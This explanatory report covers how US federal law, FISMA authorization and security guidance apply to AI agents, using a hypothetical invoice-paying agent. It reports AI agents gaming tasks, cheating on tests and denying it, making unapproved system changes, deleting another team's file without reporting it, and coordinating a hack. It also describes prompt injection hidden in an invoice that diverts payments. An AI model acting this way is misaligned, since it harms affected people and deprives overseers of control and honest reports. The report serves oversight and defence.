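# Permissions and accountability for AI agents in government: FISMA, CIO oversight and the law

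## What an AI agent in a government office is, and which rules bind it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools, accounts and other computer systems, with limited human supervision. In 2026, several United States federal agencies were running agents or paying for their development, for work ranging from help-desk requests to defending military networks. Most of the law governing what an agent may do in a federal office is older than the technology. The core of that law is a 2014 statute on information security, supplemented by rules on who may approve a payment or sign a decision, White House memoranda on AI, and technical standards. It is unclear how well rules written for employees and conventional software fit a program that chooses its own next step.

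### Chatbots, scripted bots and agents

StateChat, the State Department's chatbot, translates text and answers questions about the department's manual. It had roughly 58,000 users in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). The department's chief information officer (CIO), the official in charge of its information technology, wants the next tool to carry out tasks too. In Briefly's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks*, the CIO describes software that tells an employee how much leave remains and then files the leave slip, "which is in a different system". An employee may notice a chatbot's mistake about the number of days before acting on it, but an agent that makes the same mistake will already have filed a wrong request in the personnel system.

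Conventional automation acts on other systems too. At the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, a team of employees looks for repetitive tasks and builds software bots that work through them around the clock, according to the agency's *DLA News Archive* (2026). In this technique, called robotic process automation, a person writes out every step beforehand and the bot repeats them. An auditor can read the script and know what the bot will do with a given input. People give an AI agent a goal and a set of tools instead of a script. The model works out the steps as it goes, partly from what it reads along the way, and two runs on the same input can differ.

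The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, also centers its definition on the model. *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (McMurrough, Skeath and Ramirez, 2026) summarizes agentic systems as ones that "fundamentally rely on an AI model" to interpret and reason about the state of the world. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) draws finer distinctions, sorting government AI into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. It separates two classes only where the technical difference changes something a citizen or an auditor can do, such as contest a decision or inspect its logic. In this typology, a scripted bot is hand-coded and StateChat is general-purpose. In the study's sample of highly cited papers, 31% motivated their work with a different kind of system from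 the one they studied, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system supported. Evidence about "AI in government" may therefore come from software that never interacted with another system.

### What agencies use agents for

The State Department has the best-documented civilian project. In April 2026 its acting chief data and AI officer, Amy Ritualo, said the department was still "at an exploration stage", FedScoop reported. By July it had started a $17.3 million project with money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. The agents are meant to handle help-desk processes and assist with research and scenario planning, and employees will be able to build their own. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reports that the fund expects the project to save more than 100,000 staff hours a year once it is fully running, and promises that a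 person will review "every automated decision". That promise may be hard to reconcile with the forecast, since each review takes up some of the time that the agent saves.

Ritualo hopes to use agents later for a larger job, relocating the thousands of diplomats who change posts every two or three years. Each move can involve children, schools and pets, and the process spans dozens of the department's systems. Ritualo said employees will be responsible for whatever agents do on their behalf, and agents will make no foreign policy decisions.

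Military agencies report more agents but give less detail about them. The Defense Logistics Agency's CIO said the agency had nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" running autonomously in September 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). In March the agency was calling its scripted programs "bots", so the figure is weak evidence of how many plan their own steps. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, with roles including network analyst. For comparison, federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI of all kinds in 2025, according to a tally cited in Smith (2026), *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*.

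### Which texts bind an agency

An official who wants to know whether an agent may do something has to read several layers of text, and they differ in force.

| Text | Who issues it | Force on a civilian agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Congress | Binds, and overrides everything below it |
| Executive order | The president | Binds executive agencies, within the limits of statute |
| OMB memorandum | Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House | Binds the agencies it covers until OMB replaces it or it expires |
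| NIST standard | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department | Binds where a statute, a mandatory standard or OMB requires its use; otherwise advises |
| Agency policy | The agency's own leadership | Binds the agency's staff, and its contractors through their contracts |

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not change the wording of statutes, which a president has no power to amend. It also leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged until someone amends them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*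 (2026).

The president's order changed no legal definition, because for the meaning of SI it used the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress had already enacted in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" toward objectives that people define. An agent that files a leave slip met this definition before the order and still does. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to propose a statutory definition of SI, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. Only Congress can enact one. In December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the State and Energy departments were using both terms, sometimes on the same web page. Readers can take "SI"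 in a federal document to mean AI as the statute defines it.

Within those limits, an executive order has "the force of law", as the American Presidency Project defines it, and presidents use orders to give OMB tasks. Government Technology reported that an order of January 2025 gave OMB 60 days to rewrite its two memoranda on AI but did not change "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". The White House (2025) announced the replacements that April, including M-25-21, which covers agencies' own use of AI. An agency that had based its procedures on the 2024 text had to check them against a new one about a year later.

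OMB's memoranda are written as orders with deadlines. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) requires agencies to change their procurement policies by March 11, 2026, and lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (OMB, 2026) required the top CIO of each covered agency to report to OMB by the tenth of every month on behalf of all the agency's bureaus, and cited the sections of the US Code that supported the requirement. That duty was due to end after six reports, in October 2026. Outsiders can seldom sue over a breach of such a memorandum. OMB's leverage comes from its influence over agency budgets and the president's authority over agency heads.

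NIST issues both binding and voluntary publications. A separate statute lets the secretary of commerce make NIST's security standards compulsory for federal systems. One of these standards, FIPS 200, requires agencies to choose safeguards from a catalogue called SP 800-53, so the catalogue is also binding, although NIST labels it a guideline. No such standard requires agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so it is voluntary unless OMB or the agency adopts part of it.

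On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on agentic AI. They warned of gaps in accountability and of "privilege escalation", in which a program gains more access than anyone meant to give it. The guidance is only advisory, but federal agencies must follow binding operational directives, which CISA's parent department can issue under the 2014 statute.

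### FISMA and the officials it relies on

In 1987, Congress assigned NIST to write security standards for civilian government computers. In 2002 it passed a law, known as FISMA, that required every agency to run a security program and undergo a yearly evaluation. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, also called FISMA, replaced that law. It kept OMB in charge of policy, gave the Department of Homeland Security the operational role, and required agencies to tell Congress about major incidents within seven days.

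FISMA requires agencies to protect information and information systems against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction. They must do so in proportion to the harm a failure would cause, so a payment system needs more protection than a system that posts cafeteria menus. The duty extends to systems that contractors run for the agency. For national security systems, which include many military networks, the defense and intelligence agencies set the standards instead of NIST.

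The act applies to AI agents whether or not it uses the words "AI" or "agent". The US Code defines an information system as a discrete set of information resources organized to collect, process, maintain, use, share, disseminate or dispose of information. Information resources include equipment, technology, money and personnel. A language model, the code that connects it to a database, the account it logs in with and the log of its actions all fall within these definitions. An agency may treat an agent as a system of its own or as a component of a larger one, but it must do one or the other.

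The government has kept to these general categories as AI has spread. In June 2026 the president told agencies to prioritize the cyber defense of civilian federal "information systems", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Similarly, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) applies the existing statutory definition of a federal record to the inputs, outputs and audit trails of AI, with no amendment from Congress.

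Most of the harms FISMA lists must be "unauthorized", but an agent can do damage with access that someone properly gave it. The act's definition of integrity is broader. It includes guarding against "improper" changes to information, which could cover a wrong entry made from a valid account. How far "improper" extends is much less settled than whether the act applies to agents.

FISMA makes the agency head responsible for all of this and has the head delegate to the CIO the authority to ensure compliance. CIOs already had a legal basis for their role in a 1996 statute on federal IT. A senior official called the authorizing official signs the authorization to operate, a decision to accept the risk of running a given system after an assessment of its safeguards, and then answers for that risk. This role has a weaker legal basis than the CIO's because it comes from OMB policy and NIST's procedures,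 and FISMA does not mention it.

The chief AI officer is the newest position, created by a 2023 executive order and OMB's memoranda, so OMB can reshape it without Congress. The holder coordinates the agency's use of AI and can waive some of the safeguards for high-impact AI, OMB's category for systems that weigh heavily in decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. Memorandum text posted by the ACLU (2025) lets some agencies fill the position at Grade 14 of the civil service scale, one grade below the top, although the holder is expected to deal regularly with the deputy secretary. The inspector general is the agency's independent auditor and investigator, whose office evaluates the security program every year under FISMA and reports to Congress and the agency head.

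### The invoice agent

Suppose a civilian agency buys printer maintenance from a small company, which emails an invoice for $4,200. Today an employee in the payments office opens the invoice, finds the contract, checks the invoice's price and hours against it, confirms that someone recorded the work as done, and checks that the bank account matches the company's registration. The agency wants an AI agent to do these steps instead.

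The agent reads the email and its attachment, the contract file, the record of completed work and the company's entry in the government's vendor register. To do this, it uses the agency's mail system, contract database and financial system, and a register that another agency runs. The financial system leads to the Treasury Department, which sends the money. The government controls the source of everything except the invoice, where a stranger can write anything, including text addressed to the agent.

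The agency could build the agent in three versions:

- **It recommends.** The agent can read all four sources and write a note: pay, reject or ask the vendor a question. An employee enters the payment by hand.
- **It prepares.** The agent also has an account in the financial system that can create a draft payment. An employee opens the draft and approves it or sends it back.
- **It releases.** For invoices under a fixed limit, say $5,000, the agent's account can send the payment on to Treasury. Larger invoices still go to an employee.

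All three versions can use the same model, instructions and invoices, and differ only in whether one account can read, draft or release. FISMA covers every version, since each handles agency information on agency systems. Federal law also requires a certifying officer, an official who vouches that a payment is lawful and is personally liable if it is not. An employee looks at the $4,200 invoice before it is paid in the first two versions, but in the third, an auditor may be the first person to see it.

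## Why an agent gets no trust by default

The invoice agent's power should depend on how far the agency can rely on it, and most of the usual reasons for relying on an employee do not apply. An employee knows whose orders count, works slowly enough for a colleague to check, and can be fired or imprisoned for stealing. A supervisor who has watched someone handle invoices for a year also has a fair idea of what that person will do next month. An AI agent may take instructions from whatever it reads, can act faster than people can check, and cannot be punished, and tests predict its behavior only roughly. If these claims hold, good trial results are not enough reason to let the agent's account release money. An official who will answer for the outcome has to grant that power for a stated task and be able to withdraw it.

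### Instructions hidden in an invoice

Suppose the printer company's next invoice, again for $4,200, has an extra line in pale grey type at the bottom, addressed to the software processing it. According to this line, the vendor has changed banks and payment should go to the new account, which the agency has already confirmed. An employee who noticed it would probably phone the vendor. The agent may treat the line as part of its instructions and skip the check against the vendor register.

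In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. The effect depends on what the agent's account can do. If the agent only makes recommendations, the attack produces a misleading one. If it prepares payments, an employee receives a draft with the wrong bank account and may not notice the error. If it releases payments under $5,000, the attacker gets the money.

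*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to how an agent's software generally joins the developer's trusted instructions and outside material into one input for the model. The model then has no reliable way to tell the agency's orders from a stranger's text. Attackers used to exploit a similar weakness in databases by typing commands into web forms, and programmers largely stopped them by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equally strict separation. Developers train them to give some instructions priority over others, which makes an attack less likely to work but does not rule it out.

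### How often the attacks work

CAISI's tests from January 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how misleading a single figure can be. The testers used agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the hardest models to hijack. They ran the tests in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. Each test gave the agent an ordinary task and planted instructions for a harmful one in the material it would read. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time on tasks the attackers had not used while developing it.

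Repeating an attack also helped the attackers, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. A vendor who sends an invoice every month can make many attempts, and can tell from each payment whether the last one worked.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a much larger test, a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from late 2025 in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one of these scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hijacked assistant marks a warning about a contract deadline as read and returns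 an ordinary-looking summary that omits it.

Every model failed at least once. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable with CAISI's 81%, which is the success rate of one polished attack, while the contest's rates include every clumsy first try. But the contest's attackers had more help than a dishonest vendor would have, since they could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

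Even the lowest rate matters when attempts take little effort. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, someone who sent 100 doctored invoices would have about a 39% chance that at least one worked. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. In the contest, though, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the entrants were not running out of attacks that worked.

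More recent results are similar. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in October. OpenAI found its GPT-6 Sol model 99.99% robust against direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% robust against indirect ones, in which the attacker's text arrives in outside material. The doctored invoice is an indirect attack, so the relevant failure rate is about one in 35. The security company Gray Swan, which hosted the contest, held another in November 2026 with 24 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. The contests used different challenges, so comparing their figures does not measure progress.

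### Misbehavior without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody is trying to trick it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an Australian intelligence and cybersecurity agency, highlighted a case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant booking gym classes made unapproved changes to the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not reverse the removal. The agent had done its task in a way the user did not intend, a failure known as specification gaming. An invoice agent told to clear a backlog could similarly mark printer repairs as complete when nobody had recorded them.

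Gray Swan measures a closely related failure, reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

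OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance, so an agency can learn a good deal from such a test when choosing a model. It cannot rely on this score alone, because Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the leaders but were among the strongest against prompt injection.

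The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online.

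A good test score is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave in conditions the test left out. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, in which agents could see each other's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat pass the check. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid set up these conditions deliberately, and an agency's agents may never share their work in this way. But the State Department plans to let employees build their own agents, and nobody can test every combination in advance.

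### Speed, punishment and who answers

If an employee approves a bad invoice, a colleague may spot the problem before the next one goes out, but an agent could release a whole queue in minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) concluded from the hack that companies need to detect and counter such activity faster than humans can. Automated monitoring can help, but an official then has to decide how far to rely on the monitor.

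Punishment is a different kind of problem because better engineering would not solve it. The government controls its payments partly through fear of consequences, such as the certifying officer's personal liability. An agent has no salary, career or liberty to lose. Switching it off or replacing the model may prevent a repeat, but doesn't give the agent a reason to take care beforehand, as the threat of a fine does for a person.

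Written threats have some effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks with and without instructions not to cheat. The harshest version, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under that version, and four cheated more in response to an instruction. An agency should tell its invoice agent to ignore orders it finds in invoices, but it should also assume that the agent will sometimes follow them anyway.

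Since the agent cannot answer for a payment, a person has to. Suppose the head of the payments office lets the agent draft payments for printer maintenance, up to $5,000 each, until the end of the fiscal year. The office then knows who made the decision and what it covers. If the agent starts drafting payments for furniture, it has gone beyond its task, however sensible the purchases look. The head of the office must also be able to stop the agent the same day. Good performance can justify broader permissions later, but the agent does not gain them just because nobody has complained.

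*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports a March 2026 workshop of 30 experts, lists four requirements for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. Naming a person on a form is not enough to meet them. An official who sees only the agent's finished payment file may lack the information, because the important event could have happened several steps earlier and a vendor may hold the logs. Jenkins and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to revoke an approval, and how oversight duties should change when someone updates the agent or connects it to a new tool. Both questions matter for the payments office. For example, if the vendor replaces the model in March, the evidence from the January trial is about a different agent from the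 one in use.

### What six security agencies advise

Six agencies took much the same position in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from May 2026 hosted by the Australian Signals Directorate. They tell organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and they sort the dangers into five categories, each with an invented example.

| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
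| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or fails to separate agents from each other | An attacker gets from a customer-support agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
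| Behavior | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | An agent that installs updates also deletes security logs, because a user without the right to do so asked it to |
| Structural | Errors spread through connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other vague subtasks until the system strains, then accept false results |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and scattered logs do not show which one erred |

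In a procurement case similar to that of the invoice agent, an organization uses an agent to manage purchase approvals and correspondence with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account. Security specialists call it a "confused deputy" problem when someone with little power gets a more powerful program to act for them.

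A conventional program with the same access would expose the organization to much the same theft. This fits the agencies' view that organizations should manage agents within their existing cybersecurity programs. It also supports the long-standing rule of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The language model makes that rule more important because an attacker may be able to steer the agent with a sentence in an invoice, without breaking into anything.

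The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They recommend classifying an agent's actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility, but set no dollar limit. The draft payment is fairly safe by those criteria, since an employee can delete it. A released payment may be impossible to recover once the attacker has emptied the account. Even the version that only makes recommendations reads vendors' bank details, which many agencies would consider sensitive, so a strict reading of the advice could exclude all three versions.

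The rest of the joint guidance supports a looser reading, because it recommends that a person approve high-stakes actions. That safeguard would be unnecessary if agents were never used for them. The agencies probably mean the restriction to apply mainly to what an agent does alone. US agencies have already gone further, since the Army plans to use a team of agents to protect military networks, which is not a low-risk task.

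### Employees make mistakes too

The case for caution can seem to hold agents to a standard that people do not meet. Criminals send payment offices false notices of a changed bank account, and some employees believe them. None of the tests above gave employees the same doctored material, so they cannot show that an agent is easier to fool than a clerk. If an agency found that its agent caught more false invoices than its staff did, including ones written by a skilled attacker, it would have good reason to give the agent more of the checking.

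An agent does not merit trust by default, because its failures are more likely to repeat than a human clerk's. A trick that fools one clerk may fail on another, but copies of an agent share the same weakness, and switching to another model may not remove it. In a large red-teaming competition, Dziemian and colleagues found general-purpose attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones. An attacker could therefore practice on a strong public model before targeting an agency that uses a cheaper, weaker one.

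A deceived employee can also remember that the caller sounded odd, and may report it. The successful attacks in the contest usually left no trace in the agent's final answer. The step-by-step records might show what happened, but they are long and hard for a person to read.

Employees do not get trust by default either. A new clerk in the payments office gets a restricted account, a supervisor and a limit on what they may approve, and loses the account when they leave. The agency explicitly trusts a named person to do a particular job. The objection is therefore a good reason not to demand perfection from agents, but it does little to justify giving them fewer limits than a new employee.

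### What tight limits cost

Limits also have drawbacks. In May 2026 the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy institute, argued that many US agencies "could derive enormous value from AI agents" but fail to deploy them because of a risk-averse culture and fears about security. It cites CAISI's view that such concerns "hinder adoption today". An agency might forgo savings in staff time like those the State Department's project is meant to achieve. When an invoice takes three weeks to be signed, the vendor is also paid late, which may hurt a small company.

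An agent can provide much of the benefit without the power to pay, though. Finding the contract, comparing the hours and checking the bank account probably take an employee longer than approving the payment, and an agent that only prepares payments can do all three. An agency would have to measure how much time this saves once an employee has checked each draft.

The May guidance also allows for expansion. It recommends starting with limited access and increasing an agent's independence in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce it. The payments office could begin with recommendations, compare them with employees' decisions for several months, test the agent with doctored invoices, and then let it prepare drafts. It might eventually let the agent release small payments to vendors whose bank details have not changed for years. This approach would delay part of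 the benefit, which the guidance explicitly accepts. Until standards mature, it puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

That order of priorities is easier to defend for payments than for government tasks in general. If an agent sorts incoming mail into the wrong folder, someone can move it back, and months of supervised trials might cost more than the errors. The test results partly justify the security fears that the institute describes, and its brief treats hijacking and unreliable behavior as problems to solve. An official who can limit an agent to one task and stop it quickly has less reason to refuse it altogether.

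## How a system with an agent in it is authorized under FISMA

Before the invoice agent handles a real invoice, the authorizing official has to sign an authorization to operate (ATO) for the system it runs in. Agencies decide whether to authorize a system through the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step procedure that NIST wrote for all information systems. An assessor can inspect an agent's accounts and connections like those of any other program. The procedure suits the model less well, because much of it assumes that a system behaves the same way each time and changes only when someone decides to change it.

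The steps below follow NIST's own summary, with the people who usually carry them out.

| Step | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | The agency's mission, systems and known threats | Agency leaders, the CIO and the system's owner | Named roles, a tolerable level of risk and a boundary around the system |
| Categorize | A list of the information the system handles | The system's owner and the owners of the information | An impact level: low, moderate or high |
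| Select | The impact level and a risk assessment | The system's owner and security staff | A security plan listing the controls (safeguards) |
| Implement | The approved plan | Developers, contractors and the system's owner | Working controls and a description of each |
| Assess | The plan and the built system | Assessors, who must be independent at moderate and high impact | A report on which controls work, and a list of repairs |
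| Authorize | The plan, the report and the list of repairs | The authorizing official | A signed approval with conditions, or a denial |
| Monitor | Changes, new threats and fresh test results | The system's owner, security staff and the authorizing official | Continued approval, new conditions or withdrawal |

### Prepare: where the system ends

In the preparation step of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, an agency assigns the main roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and plans how it will monitor its systems. It also sets the authorization boundary, which defines what the authorization to operate (ATO) will cover.

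For the invoice agent, the boundary clearly includes the software that runs the agent, its written instructions, its account and its logs. The mail system, the contract database and the financial system already have ATOs, another agency runs the vendor register, and a company may host the model. The payments office could make the agent a component of the financial system, so that one official is responsible for both, but that would mean reopening the approval of a much larger system. Treating the agent as a separate system means less paperwork, but the most dangerous point is then a connection between two systems that may have different officials in charge. The framework lets those officials authorize a system jointly, but their approval lasts only as long as they agree.

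NIST warns agencies to take care when dividing a system into parts. If the payments office treats the part that reads email as unimportant and protects it lightly, an attacker can use it to reach the rest. NIST had office networks in mind, but the warning applies equally to a system with an agent in it, which an attacker can target with a doctored invoice.

Outside tools make the boundary harder to draw. Developers of a conventional program usually decide in advance which systems it will connect to. An agent chooses among its tools as it works, and if it can browse the web or call other agents, nobody can list its connections beforehand. An agency can solve much of this by approving a fixed list of tools and using other software to block everything else. The invoice agent would lose little, since it needs only four sources. The limit would burden the State Department more, because it wants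 employees to build their own agents and each new tool could change the boundary.

FISMA also covers systems that contractors run. In the framework, NIST acknowledges that an agency may have little control over an outside service, that the service may change quickly, and that the usual testing before deployment may not be feasible. The agency can add safeguards, accept more risk, find a provider it trusts more, or do without the service. A model that a vendor hosts and updates closely fits NIST's description of an outside service, and FedRAMP, the federal program that certifies cloud services, addresses only part of the problem.

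An ATO also applies to a particular use. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the official approves a combination of people, procedures and technology for one mission. If the travel office wants to use the same agent to check hotel receipts, the payments office's ATO does not cover it.

### Categorize: how bad a failure would be

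A standard from 2004, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, known as FIPS 199, tells agencies how to set the impact level. For each type of information, the agency estimates the harm if someone saw it without permission (a loss of confidentiality), if someone improperly changed or destroyed it (integrity), or if the people who need it could not get it (availability). A limited harm counts as low, a serious one as moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one as high. FIPS 199 writes the result, the security category (SC), like this:

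SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

To categorize a whole system, the agency takes the highest rating under each heading from all the information in the system. The highest of those three ratings then sets the system's level:

Level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The payments office might rate the invoice agent's information as follows.

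| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices and contract files | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Vendors' bank details | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Draft and released payments | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

A leaked invoice for printer repairs would do little harm, but an altered bank account could send money to a thief. If the agent stopped working for a day, employees could process invoices by hand. The system's category is {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}, so its level is moderate. A single high rating would have made the whole system high-impact. Knox Systems, a cloud security vendor, summarizes a NIST example in which law enforcement investigations are high-impact because confidentiality is high, though integrity and availability are moderate.

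These ratings are judgments, and another agency could reasonably choose differently. Because the $5,000 limit on each invoice does not cap the total, an agent that released 2,000 false invoices of $4,999 each would cost the agency just under $10 million. A large department might call that loss serious, while a small agency might call it catastrophic and rate integrity high.

The formula is also a poor guide to how much independence an agent should have. All three versions of the invoice agent read the same bank details, so all three could be categorized as moderate, although only one can send money. FIPS 199 measures the harm a failure would cause but not its likelihood, so a moderate level does not mean that an agent's behavior poses a moderate risk. Prompt injection mainly affects the likelihood, which the agency considers when it assesses risk and chooses controls.

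### Select: from a level to a list of controls

The agency starts from a baseline, a standard set of controls for the system's level. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) contains one for each of the three levels, plus a privacy baseline that applies at any level. cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* counts the entries, including enhancements (additions that strengthen a basic control).

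| Controls and enhancements | Low | Moderate | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All families | 149 | 287 | 370 |
| Access control | 11 | 39 | 46 |
| Audit and accountability | 10 | 16 | 25 |

The privacy baseline has 96 entries, but some of them also appear in the security baselines, so an agency cannot add the counts to get a total. The largest jump between security baselines is from low to moderate, where the total nearly doubles and the number of access controls more than triples. A team in a hurry therefore has a reason to argue that its agent's system is low-impact.

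The baselines do not always match what an agent needs. In myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, controls on information flow between systems start at the moderate baseline, but monitoring accounts for atypical use appears only at high. An invoice agent in a moderate-impact system could also benefit from that monitoring, since it might start drafting hundreds of payments in the middle of the night. The control on logging out after a period of inactivity also starts at moderate, but it is less useful for software than for a clerk who leaves a desk.

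Agencies can correct such mismatches by tailoring the baseline, which means adding controls, replacing them or explaining why they do not apply. Training slides from CSIAC (2023), a Defense Department information center, divide the Select step into six tasks. The agency chooses the controls, tailors them, assigns them to parts of the system, documents how it will carry them out, plans the monitoring and gets the plan approved. The authorizing official approves the plan and can therefore object to a weak one before anyone builds the system.

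### NIST's unfinished overlays for AI

An overlay adjusts the controls for one kind of system so that each agency doesn't have to work out the changes alone. In August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper proposing overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. It called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS, to comply with the president's order on terminology.

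An outline from NIST (2026), written for a workshop that January, planned five publications:

- **IR 8605:** an overview and the method.
- **IR 8605A:** predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants.
- **IR 8605B:** generative AI.
- **IR 8605C:** controls for AI developers.
- **IR 8605D:** AI agents, both single and multiple.

NIST intended to publish drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on June 30, and to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. When NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), on October 20, 2026, the page still offered only the concept paper and the January outline, with no draft of IR 8605D. Since NIST planned to release the agent volume last, an agency that wants to authorize an agent in the next few months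 will probably have to tailor the controls itself.

The January outline suggests what the agent overlay might contain. It assumes a moderate-impact system with the moderate baseline already in place, and adds advice on particular controls. Under its sample entry on least privilege, for example, organizations would define minimum access rights for models as well as users. NIST also asked reviewers whether it should create controls that are not in SP 800-53, so it had not yet decided whether the existing catalogue is sufficient for AI.

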